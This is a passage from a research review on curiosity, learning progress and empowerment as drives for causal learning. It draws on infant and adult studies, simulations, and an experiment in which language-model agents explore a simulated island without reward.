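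The density of connections in the curious networks rose and then fell, as it does in a growing child. The researchers compared this curve with typical human development and estimated a simulated age of about 20 years for networks that combined curiosity with efficient wiring, and about 9 for networks without this combination. Alireza Modirshanechi of the University of Göttingen told reporters that the others might catch up with much more training. Poli thinks this is less likely because both kinds did about equally well on the training tasks. Bownds's more basic objection, in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), is that reproducing selected features of the brain doesn't show that infants' brains develop by the same algorithm. The networks are better evidence that what a learner chooses to practise affects how well it copes with new problems.

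Older children and adults can choose their own activities, which makes their preferences easier to test. Gershman reports that adults prefer tasks on which their performance improves, and that studies of four-year-olds give similar results. In one of these studies, Poli and colleagues had children guess where cartoon characters were hiding and let them switch characters whenever they liked. The children favoured characters that were new to them and characters they were getting better at finding.

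Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021) let adults divide their time among activities of different difficulty, one of which was random. The adults used their success rates to avoid the easy activities, but the models that best matched their choices also included learning progress. Success rate alone isn't enough to guide a learner, because someone who is right half the time may be still learning a game or just guessing coin tosses.

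It is less certain that following curiosity helps very young children learn more. Infants whose looking at eight months depended most on information gain tended to have higher IQ scores at three and a half, according to *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity*, but whatever made them attentive babies could also have raised their later scores. Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for a direct benefit to word learning at 20 to 23 months and didn't find one (*No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants’ novel word learning*). In a simulation by Twomey and Westermann (2017, *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*), a network that chose its own pictures learned most when it maximised novelty relative to what it had already learned, but how much it gained depended on the range of pictures and how readily the network changed.

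### Thirteen agents on an island

The robot dog had a program that computed its progress and rewarded the dog for it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) asked what a capable agent would do with no reward. They left 13 language-model agents, each on its own copy of a simulated island, for 30 hours. The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.7.

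The island had 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest named the Spire. The agent read a list of where everything was and could move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. Every hour, the researchers' program cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island. The agent kept only its own files, including a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

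The agents built towers, spelled out names in cubes, bowled with the rock and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Eight of them got onto the Spire, which was too tall to climb without building a way up. The first got there in the second hour and the last in the thirtieth. Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this meets behavioural criteria for play, such as inventing unnecessary rules and returning to an activity in new forms, but they don't claim that the agents enjoyed it.

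Some of the activity was closer to science. Agent 9 noticed that a cube flew higher if the agent threw it while jumping. A gentle upward throw from the ground peaked at a height of 8.77, and the same throw on the way up in a jump peaked at 25.62. The agent proposed that the cube inherits the thrower's velocity. If so, a throw on the way down should peak lower than one from the ground, and it did, at 8.07. If the jump's extra height were the explanation, this throw should have peaked higher, because a falling agent is still above the ground. The researchers hadn't known that cubes on their island inherited the thrower's velocity. An AI coding tool had added the rule when it wrote the program.

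The agents could also misjudge their results. Agent 10 "juggled" two cubes for ten cycles and built a monument to the achievement. It then ran 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds, realised that a single throw takes longer than that to come down, and cancelled the record. It had been grabbing each cube again almost as soon as it let go. One agent made no such check and kept its conclusion that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape. The island has no air resistance, and the agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable.

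Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour for each of four tasks and compared these agents with 13 others that were identical except for their blank memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
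| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The underlying model was the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the files. To find out which entries mattered, the researchers deleted particular ones from three agents' files and gave both versions of each agent five attempts at every task. Agent 2 lost its notes on making extra cubes by throwing the rock hard. Its average fell from six five-block towers to two, the most that the original 12 cubes allow, and it did as well as before on the other tasks. Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump, and its time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the task that allowed climbing, probably because it went back to carrying them up.

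Deleting a note could also help. Agent 7 had wrongly written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them into position instead. Its towers grew taller once the note was gone. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifts the body, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, although other agents jumped onto them repeatedly. The block players who avoided every white block after one loss had the same problem, since a learner who stops testing a belief can't find out that it is wrong.

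These deletions show that specific written knowledge caused specific later successes. They cover only three agents, which the researchers picked because of what the agents had written. The experiment also can't show that free play teaches more than other ways of spending 30 hours, because no group spent that time on assigned tasks, which might have taught it more about towers.

### Whether the instructions made them curious

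Each agent in the main runs had a character file that described it as naturally curious, easily bored and loving exploration. The agents might have been acting out this description, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more without the file and with a much shorter general prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This weakens the sceptic's case, but the five agents still had some encouragement. In the template for the knowledge file, they were asked to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which is close to an instruction to experiment. The automatic message also kept them from stopping. The comparison covers only the range of activities, not how much the agents learned or how well they would have done on the later tasks.

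Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full description of a curious character, but they did far fewer kinds of things than the Opus 4.7 agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or working on their files. The description was not enough to produce the varied behaviour, and with Opus 4.7 it doesn't seem to have been necessary. Most of the difference probably comes from the models and their training, although each group also used a different company's coding assistant.

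### Sampling or investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity. A language model computes probabilities for the next word from its context, the text it is given, and its weights stay fixed while it runs. An agent can make more random choices, generate many answers and pick the best, or fetch documents from a store. These methods change the model's input or how a program samples its output, but the researchers argue that none of them improves a model of the world that the agent acts on.

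Amayuelas and colleagues compare two agents investigating a new material. The first generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. The second works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the most informative experiment, revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment. The researchers would call only the second agent curious. They set four conditions for curiosity within a given problem and a fifth for open-ended curiosity, and give a behavioural test for each of the first four.

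| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Forecast how the world will respond to its actions | Score its forecasts against what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those forecasts from what it observes now | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent without the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions because they should improve its forecasts | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops when researchers remove the curiosity signal |
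| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned beyond the current context | Its accuracy survives a reset that keeps its stored memory, but not one that wipes it |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

The island agents do best on keeping what they learned. Hourly resets wiped their context but kept their files, and agents with blank files provide a comparison. This is close to the proposed test, but Cloos and colleagues measured task success rather than forecast accuracy. The same results are indirect evidence that the agents learned from their observations. The false notes count as evidence too, since an agent can update its forecasts and make them worse.

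At least some agents predicted how the island would respond. Before trying a throw during a fall, Agent 9 predicted the result, and its notes included a rough formula for how high a block would go. But nobody scored such predictions across all 13 agents, so we don't know how often they were right. The agents also chose their own questions, within a small world that the researchers had built and partly designed for discovery. A system called AutoDiscovery similarly chooses its own questions about datasets that people supply. Amayuelas and colleagues judge that it nearly meets the fifth condition.

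The condition about acting to learn is the hardest to establish. Agent 9's throw during the fall looks like an action chosen for what it would reveal. Yet its final notes contained a prediction about throws from the top of the Spire, marked "untested", and it spent most of its last 15 hours arranging cubes into stars, hexagrams and constellations. An agent that chose its actions mainly for what they would teach it would surely have gone up and thrown the block. The proposed test also needs a curiosity signal that can be removed. The closest thing the island agents had to one was the description of a curious character. Removing it made no clear difference, so either their curiosity lay elsewhere in the model or something else drove them.

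Amayuelas and colleagues say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the system lacks it. They also don't require the weights to change. In their view, WorldLLM meets the first four conditions with fixed weights, by revising hypotheses written in ordinary language and choosing actions that test them. The fixed weights in their main argument therefore matter less than whether expected learning guides the agent's actions. WorldLLM did best when it sought prediction error. A version that sought learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

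The opposing view is that learning within the context can already be enough. As an agent reads more results, its predictions about the next one improve, and researchers have shown that this can amount to an implicit form of Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such learning can satisfy the conditions about predicting and updating, but object that the improvement disappears once the results drop out of the context, and that it doesn't by itself determine which action the agent takes. The island agents largely overcame the forgetting problem by writing their conclusions down. The objection about choosing actions still stands despite GPT-5's high score on the nexiom machine, since an agent can solve that problem by trying all 15 combinations in any order.

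Elmoznino and colleagues examine whether learning in context could supply the reward for choosing informative actions. Their reward compares how well a model predicts later observations with and without seeing a particular result. They prove that this comparison can fail to measure learning when each situation depends on the one before. Suppose chance affects where a thrown cube lands. Seeing where it landed makes the next glimpse of the cube much easier to predict, because the cube is still there, so the agent is rewarded even though it has learned nothing about throwing. No reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions can avoid such errors in every environment of this kind.

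The problem goes away when each result depends only on the action and on fixed hidden facts, as when someone puts a fresh set of blocks on a blicket detector. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the number of tests grows. In controlled experiments, agents trained on this reward learned to explore optimally, but the researchers had to train a policy specifically to seek it. An ordinary language model might learn just as much from each result and still choose its next test for some other reason.

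## Empowerment: seeking control as a way to find causes

A robot rewarded for learning progress can earn as much by learning to predict the trains outside its window as by learning to work a lamp, but only the lamp can show it what its own actions cause. A reward for empowerment would leave out the trains. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one quantity that could stand in for many particular goals. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. All of these bring more options. The researchers measured options by the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe:

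empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is an action, or a planned sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors pick up afterward. H(S) is the uncertainty about that observation, in bits, before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference is called mutual information. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so "max" means the highest value that any mix of actions can give.

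*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea by comparing light controls. If every setting is equally likely, the calculations for three such controls are as follows.

| Control | Uncertainty about the light if the setting is unknown | Uncertainty if the setting is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
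| Reliable dial with eight brightness levels | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Dial that picks one of eight levels at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

A switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten falls between the last two, at 0.53 bits.

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does. A man who never turns his light off sends no information through the switch, but his empowerment is still 1 bit because he could turn it off. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the shell that is left. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures how much influence a robot leaves to a person, likewise uses the best mix of actions to score a situation, not to predict behaviour. Empowerment also depends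 only on effects the agent can sense. If a woman's button rings a bell too far away for her to hear, the bell adds nothing to her empowerment.

Empowerment also depends on how many steps the agent looks ahead. Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions. In two steps it can reach 13 tiles from the middle of the room, which gives 3.7 bits of empowerment, but only 6 from a corner, which gives 2.6. A robot that seeks empowerment would therefore leave the corner. It would also ignore a television showing static, since nothing it does affects the static. But a television on which it can reliably select any of 1,000 different channels offers almost 10 bits, so the robot might stay there indefinitely.

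### Gopnik's argument

In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, Gopnik (2024) argues that seeking empowerment and learning causes are closely related. She starts from the interventionist view that X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y. An agent has high empowerment when changing its action reliably changes the outcome. The links that give an agent control are therefore links it can use to intervene, which makes them causal on this view. Gopnik concludes that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing its empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, even if that model is only implicit.

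If she is right, children could avoid much of the calculation that makes Bayesian causal learning so hard. They could look for outcomes that reliably follow their own or other people's actions and build larger models from these links, rather than compare thousands of possible graphs. Mutual information is also hard to calculate exactly, but Yiu and colleagues suggest that children might begin with simple correlations between actions and outcomes.

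The argument holds only if actions are clean interventions, unlike those of the woman who lights the lamp only when she hears the fan. If the fan runs half the time and she always responds, her actions share 1 bit of information with the fan's state, although the lamp doesn't affect the fan. Klyubin and colleagues avoid mistaking this correlation for control by defining empowerment for an agent that is free to choose any actions, whatever it has sensed. In their 2008 version, the actions come from a random source independent of everything else, like an experimenter's coin toss. The woman's empowerment over the fan is then 0. But a robot that estimated mutual information from its own habits could still mistake correlation for control. Yiu and colleagues reply that deliberate actions are often clean enough.

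Even a clean action may not show everything the learner wants to know. The girl whose brother always uses two blocks can turn the box on and off by moving both together. That gives her 1 bit of control over the light, the maximum for a light with two states. Finding out which block works wouldn't give her more control. Knowing this would help if she lost the blue block, but a reward for present control gives her no reason to prepare for that.

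Agents can't control every cause. Nobody can move the moon, for example, so it adds nothing directly to anyone's empowerment. Yiu and colleagues, much like Woodward, still count the moon as a cause of the tides, but classifying it as a cause doesn't give an agent a reward for discovering it.

Knowing about such a cause can still increase control indirectly. Suppose a sailor can leave a harbour by a north or a south channel. At high tide the north channel takes her to an island and the south channel brings her back to the beach, and at low tide the reverse happens. If the two tides are equally likely and she can't tell them apart, her choice of channel gives her 0 bits of control over where she lands, but it gives her 1 bit if she can work out the tide from the moon. Klyubin and colleagues allow for this with a version of empowerment that depends on what the agent knows about its situation.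 But the sailor only needs to know that the moon and the tide are correlated, and she would reach the island just as reliably if she believed that the tides moved the moon.

An agent can also gain control without learning anything. If an electrician replaces a homeowner's light switch with the eight-level dial, the homeowner's empowerment over the light rises from 1 bit to 3, but they may understand the wiring no better. The agents in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) seek empowerment by altering their surroundings. Yiu and colleagues compare altering the world to engineering and learning about it to science, and count both as ways to gain empowerment. They are right that a new car pedal causes the car to move. But because such changes also raise empowerment, a gain in empowerment shows that an agent has learned something only if its world and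 body have stayed the same.

A preference for control can steer an agent away from things it doesn't understand. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, give the example of slippery ice, where an agent has low empowerment because it can't control where it ends up. An agent that avoided the ice would miss what it could learn there, such as what makes the ice slippery. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports that agents that learn to represent the world by seeking empowerment keep only the features relevant to control, and it is unclear whether these are enough to recover the full causal structure of even the controllable features.

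The word "necessarily" is therefore too strong in both directions. Empowerment, as originally defined, doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so someone who has never touched a switch has as much of it as someone who uses the switch daily. Yiu and colleagues concede that the existing mathematics doesn't fully capture the link they propose. It is more plausible to claim only that a learner who varies her actions to find out what she can control will discover many causes within her reach.

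### Babies and mobiles

Babies may begin learning causes this way. In the 1970s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied one end of a ribbon to a baby's foot and the other to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick more. Ordinary reward could explain this, since a baby who enjoys watching the mobile move has a reason to keep kicking.

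Yiu and colleagues point to results that fit this explanation less well. In similar experiments, babies turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to operate a mobile or some lights. They kept doing it after they stopped watching the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it had worked. J. S. Watson reported in 1972 that babies smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced the effect, but not when it occurred regardless of what they did. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself seemed to have become the reward.

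Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, used motion capture to follow 16 babies aged three to four months. The babies first lay under a still mobile. An experimenter then moved the mobile at times unrelated to the babies' movements, and their foot movement fell by 34%. The researchers then connected one foot to a sensor that turned the mobile. In the first minute, the connected foot moved 6.4 metres on average. In each baby's most active minute, it moved 10.1 metres on average. After the researchers disconnected the foot and the mobile stopped, the foot still moved 10.3 metres a minute.

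Sloan and colleagues argue that ordinary reward explains neither the early drop in kicking nor the continued kicking. The drop is evidence against the idea that a moving mobile simply excites babies into kicking. But a reward strengthens an action only if it follows that action, so a mobile that moves at unrelated times shouldn't increase kicking. Reward may also explain the continued kicking, because animals trained with food often keep responding for a while after the food stops, and the final phase of this experiment lasted only about a minute and a half.

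While connected to the mobile, the babies typically moved for about 3.2 seconds and then paused for about 2.3. A baby who only wanted to see the mobile move would do best to kick without stopping, but then she would have no evidence that it stays still when she does. If the mobile perfectly copied a baby who moved 58% of the time, her movements would carry 0.98 bits of information about its movements, close to the maximum of 1, while non-stop kicking would carry none.

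It is less clear whether the babies paused in order to find out. Sloan and colleagues also report that babies freeze when they see the mobile start to move in an unfamiliar way. Freezing would stop the mobile and produce the same alternation, so a baby could get the evidence a good experiment would provide without planning one. The smiles Watson observed are better evidence that babies value control, because he compared babies who caused an effect with babies who saw the same effect without causing it.

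### The star machines

Older children can show what they know about control by choosing between machines. Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines on a screen. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot, and changed the size of a star placed in it. The predictable machine made each star match the size of its slot. The fixed machine made every star the same size, whichever slot it went into, and the random machine made stars of all three sizes in no pattern. Participants watched nine stars go through each machine, and the results stayed on the screen.

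The researchers describe the fixed machine as controllable but not variable. However, if the user can only choose which slot to use, the fixed machine's empowerment is 0 bits, the same as the random machine's, because the choice of slot doesn't affect the outcome. The predictable machine's empowerment is 1.58 bits.

Participants then had to make new things by choosing a machine and a slot. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried out two machines themselves, using 18 stars. On one machine, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the reverse was true on the other. This tested whether people could pick out the feature they controlled and ignore the other.

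| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: extra-small star, using a new slot | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| First study: hats in three sizes | 56% | 87% | 8% to 42%, depending on the hat |
| First study: dim light bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |
| Second study: extra-large star, using a new slot | 45% | 63% | 13% |
| Second study: extra-bright star, using a new slot | 42% | 70% | 13% |
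| Second study: large hat | 59% | 72% | 17% |
| Second study: small hat | 53% | 65% | 17% |
| Second study: bright light bulb | 55% | 77% | 17% |
| Second study: dark light bulb | 55% | 58% | 17% |

Both age groups could apply what they had learned about stars to hats, and even what they had learned about size to brightness, which shows that they noticed which outcomes they could control. But a drive for empowerment may not have led them to notice, because anyone who had worked out the causal rule by Bayesian inference would choose the same slots.

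People in the first study also said which machine they would keep, either to "work to make new things" or to get more things to play with. These answers are more direct evidence of what people want.

| Group and purpose | Predictable machine | Fixed machine | Random machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, work | 39 of 80 (49%) | 25 (31%) | 16 (20%) |
| Children, play | 25 of 80 (31%) | 27 (34%) | 28 (35%) |
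| Adults, work | 90 of 120 (75%) | 22 (18%) | 8 (7%) |
| Adults, play | 71 of 120 (59%) | 25 (21%) | 24 (20%) |

(The paper's text gives 66.7% as the share of adults who chose the random machine for work, which is impossible if 75% chose the predictable one. The accompanying test statistic matches 8 adults, or 6.7%. The other statistics likewise give the counts missing from the text.)

If control is rewarding for its own sake, people should still want it when they have nothing in particular to make. Most adults did, but the children's preference for control disappeared in play, where an intrinsic motive should be easiest to see. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information, or that their answers may be noisier. The children's choices split evenly among the three options, which would also happen if they had chosen at random.

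In the second study, 73% of children and 80% of adults kept the size machine to make things bigger, and 71% of children and 88% of adults kept the brightness machine to make things brighter. The two machines offer equal control, 1.58 bits each, so these choices reflect what people were trying to make. People clearly value control that serves a goal, but the evidence that five- to ten-year-olds seek control without a goal is still weak.

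### Games with hundreds of things to make

Video games give people more freedom to choose what to do. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Four elements allow 10 pairs, counting an element with itself, but 720 objects allow 259,560, so trying every pair is impractical. The researchers measured empowerment by whether players made objects useful for making further objects, and found that it contributed to how people explored.

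This stretches the original definition, because it counts future combinations instead of measuring, in bits, how much control the player has over what they will see. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary planning, because a player who just wants a large collection also has good reason to make an object that combines with many others.

Yiu and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2023) found that empowerment also describes children's exploration of an online environment well. In that line of work, people who did better in an open-ended game tended to visit more varied states and have more empowerment. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, which suggests that novelty may be a better guide early on and control may be better later. But players who are doing well usually have more tools, and so can do more, whether or not they were seeking control.

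### How finely to look

An agent that seeks control has to decide which outcomes to count as different. The eight-level dial offers 3 bits to someone who can tell all eight levels apart, but only 1 bit to someone who distinguishes only "bright" and "dim". In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose a second kind of empowerment, representational empowerment, to guide this choice. It is the most information that edits to an agent's model can carry about the models the agent will later have. These edits, such as adding a variable or measuring one more finely, take the place of actions. Because two different models may be equally useful, the researchers compare models by which goals each one lets the agent reach.

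An experiment tested the idea on 70 people with an alchemy task. The players set the temperature, colour or weight of a flask, watched what changed in other flasks, and worked out the causal graph. Before each intervention they chose coarse, medium or fine readings. Fine readings distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose medium readings 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%. Representational empowerment best predicted the level of detail they chose, and ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they changed. Information gain predicted both choices less well.

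The researchers then gave simulated agents the same kind of problem, with medium readings the most reliable. They scored each agent's causal graphs from 0 to 1, deducting marks for missing arrows and false ones.

| How the agent chose the level of detail | How it chose interventions | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.70 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.60 |
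| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.51 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.43 |
| At random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.38 |
| At random | At random | 0.37 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.12 |

Ordinary empowerment was the best of these ways to choose interventions once the agent was looking at the right level of detail, which supports Gopnik's thesis. When the agent also used empowerment to choose the level of detail, it did much worse than acting at random, which counts against the claim that seeking control leads to an accurate causal model. The agent always chose fine readings, because more distinguishable values looked like more control, and the noise then kept it from detecting the causal arrows. This may be partly due to how the simulation estimated empowerment. Noise lowers true empowerment, as it does for the random dial, so finer readings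 don't automatically offer more control.

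## Whether curiosity rewards lead to causal knowledge

The simulated alchemists may have learned little from empowerment only because of how the simulation estimated it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) avoid this doubt by assuming that an agent maximises its intrinsic reward perfectly. They then ask whether such an agent gathers the evidence that best distinguishes between the ways its world might work.

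### An alarm and a display

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. It can hear the alarm either way. If it inspects the machine, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, the display responds to its button presses with digits and colours. The button determines the digit and a coin toss determines the colour. The agent knows this from the start, so the display can't teach it anything.

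Viteri and colleagues prove that three familiar rewards lead the agent to choose the display:

- **Counts.** There are four kinds of observation to count. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but a blank display and a silent alarm, so its first 100 bonuses add up to about 20 at most. With the display on, it can earn about 30 by pressing one button throughout.
- **Surprise.** The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise on average whichever option the agent chooses. After that, each new colour on the display is worth another bit, and a blank display is worth nothing.
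- **Empowerment.** While the display is on, the agent's choice of button carries 1 bit of information about the next digit. With the display off, the agent controls nothing.

To compare how well two policies explore, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone could use the record from one to reproduce what the other would have seen. This person can toss coins but doesn't know when, or whether, the alarm will ring. She can reproduce the playing agent's record from the inspecting agent's by copying the alarm observations and making up a display record using the known rule. Inspecting is strictly better for exploring because she can't do the reverse. The playing agent's record doesn't let her reproduce the answer to the inspection, since an alarm that has been silent so far may ring later or never, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time in both cases.

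This test is demanding because a policy's worst case determines the result. For some of their calculations, the researchers assume that the alarm has an even chance of never ringing and that each extra step of delay is half as likely as the one before. Under these assumptions, the chance that the alarm will ever ring is below 1 in 1,000 after ten silent checks. On average, then, the agent loses little more than time by choosing the display. But a patient agent seeking surprise or control would make the same choice even if the display drowned out the alarm.

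### Rewards for changing beliefs

Viteri and colleagues also examine four rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs. All four favour inspecting the alarm machine if the agent discounts later rewards. They differ in a second example, where the agent can either learn the results of four coin tosses at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. All 16 possibilities are equally likely at the start, and the total rewards are as follows.

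| Reward for each change in belief | Four results at once | Three results, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Sum of squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

An agent using either of the last two rewards would choose to learn less, because several small changes in belief earn more than one large one. Information gain and the Brier reward don't have this problem because, on average, their totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end, so spreading the evidence out earns nothing extra.

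A policy that explores strictly better always earns more information gain and more Brier reward if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a nonzero probability, and it doesn't discount future rewards. This can fail when there are infinitely many worlds. On the alarm machine, an agent that doesn't discount expects 2 bits of information in total whether it inspects or plays, because listening eventually makes it almost certain.

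This is a strong argument for information gain, but it assumes that the agent has the right list of possible worlds and updates its beliefs exactly. Real agents have to approximate. *CIG* (2026) points out that some common approximations score each step of a sequence separately, so steps that would reveal the same thing all receive full credit. A robot that planned to try the same reliable block five times would be rewarded as if it expected to learn something each time. *CIG* proposes scoring each step by what it adds to the rest of the evidence.

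The agent can't affect the alarm, so when it finds out that the alarm will ring, it learns nothing about what its actions cause. An agent that seeks information to distinguish possible worlds will learn causal structure only if the worlds it considers differ in that structure.

### What predicts people's success

In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, which preceded their study of representational empowerment, Dai and Gopnik compared three measures of how adults explore: information gain, empowerment, and entropy, which measured how evenly people spread their tests over the options.

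In the first experiment, about 40 adults spent up to ten minutes combining pairs of elements in a virtual pot, then answered 12 questions about new combinations. In the second, 40 adults built objects by choosing features such as colour, shape and texture, and tested them on a blicket detector. The detector turned on 80% of the time if an object had all the relevant features, and 20% of the time otherwise. Each person played 18 games of 30 tests.

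The table shows how much the odds of choosing a test, or of answering correctly, were multiplied when a measure was one standard deviation higher. A value of 1 means no relationship.

| Measure | Pot: choosing a test | Pot: correct answers | Detector: choosing a test | Detector: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.10 | 0.99 (unclear) | 0.87 | 0.97 (unclear) |
| Information gain | 1.12 | 0.94 (unclear) | 1.36 | 1.66 |
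| Empowerment | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.10 |

If someone had a 50% chance of judging a feature correctly, multiplying their odds by 2.10 would raise that chance to 68%. Trying a wide variety of things did not predict success in either experiment.

The detector results are more convincing than those from the pot experiment. In the pot experiment, the "information gain" formula gave higher scores to combinations a person had rarely tried, which makes it closer to a count bonus. The three measures together also predicted the answers only marginally better than a model without them. Even the detector results don't show that seeking control makes people learn. Someone who has already worked out which features matter can choose tests with more predictable results, so knowledge may have led to control. Participants were also told to find the rule and could earn a bonus, so their motives were not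 purely intrinsic.

Empowerment may have done well with the blicket detector because people were trying to explain the same light that they were trying to turn on. It may have done badly on the alarm machine because the agent can control only the display, while the unanswered question is about the alarm.

### Building causes into the reward

Designers can instead direct an agent's curiosity at causes. Many curious agents already have a model that predicts what will follow each action, and each action is an intervention. But Lange and Kording note that separating what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway is awkward unless the model is explicitly causal.

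In an early attempt, *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) gave agents many versions of an environment and rewarded them for finding a sequence of actions whose results fell into two clear groups. Suppose the blocks in these environments differ in weight and friction. How far a pushed block slides depends on both, so the results are hard to sort. Whether a block leaves the ground when lifted depends only on weight, so lifting gives two clear groups. The agents learned to lift blocks and sort them by weight without being told about weight, and they needed about 2.5 times less data than conventional supervised planners. An agent can then take blocks that it believes weigh the same and look for an action that reveals another difference.

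However, only the designers change the blocks' weights. The agent finds an action that shows the difference, so it is learning to measure a cause rather than to intervene on one.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, reward an agent for visiting situations in which it is unsure of the causal graph:

intrinsic reward = sum, over every possible arrow, of the agent's uncertainty about whether that arrow exists

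An arrow with a 50% chance of existing contributes 1 bit, and one with a 99% chance contributes only 0.08 bits. The agent keeps a separate graph for each kind of situation it has identified. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so the arrow from pushing to opening belongs only in the graph for unlocked doors. To check an arrow, the agent sets one variable and compares what happens to another with what it would have predicted without the intervention.

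Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated "chemical" environment whose variables formed either a fork (one cause with several effects) or a chain. They then measured how accurately it predicted outcomes in unfamiliar states, averaging the results over three levels of added noise.

| Method | Fork | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.6% | 50.5% |
| Without checking arrows by intervening | 46.1% | 49.9% |
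| FCDL, an earlier method for learning causal graphs | 51.6% | 49.2% |

Checking causal arrows by intervening helped in the fork but made almost no difference in the chain. The reported spread in the full method's scores was 4 to 14 percentage points, so its small lead over FCDL is weak evidence that it is better. In a simulated robot-arm task, the full method earned an average reward of 3.19, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary neural network. Accurate predictions and high rewards are only indirect evidence that an agent has learned the right causal arrows.

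### What a capable agent must have learned

A different line of research examines what an agent must know if it already performs well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changed conditions. The intuition, as the post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains, is that to keep getting a good result when conditions change, the agent has to account for what affects the result, what affects those causes, and so on.

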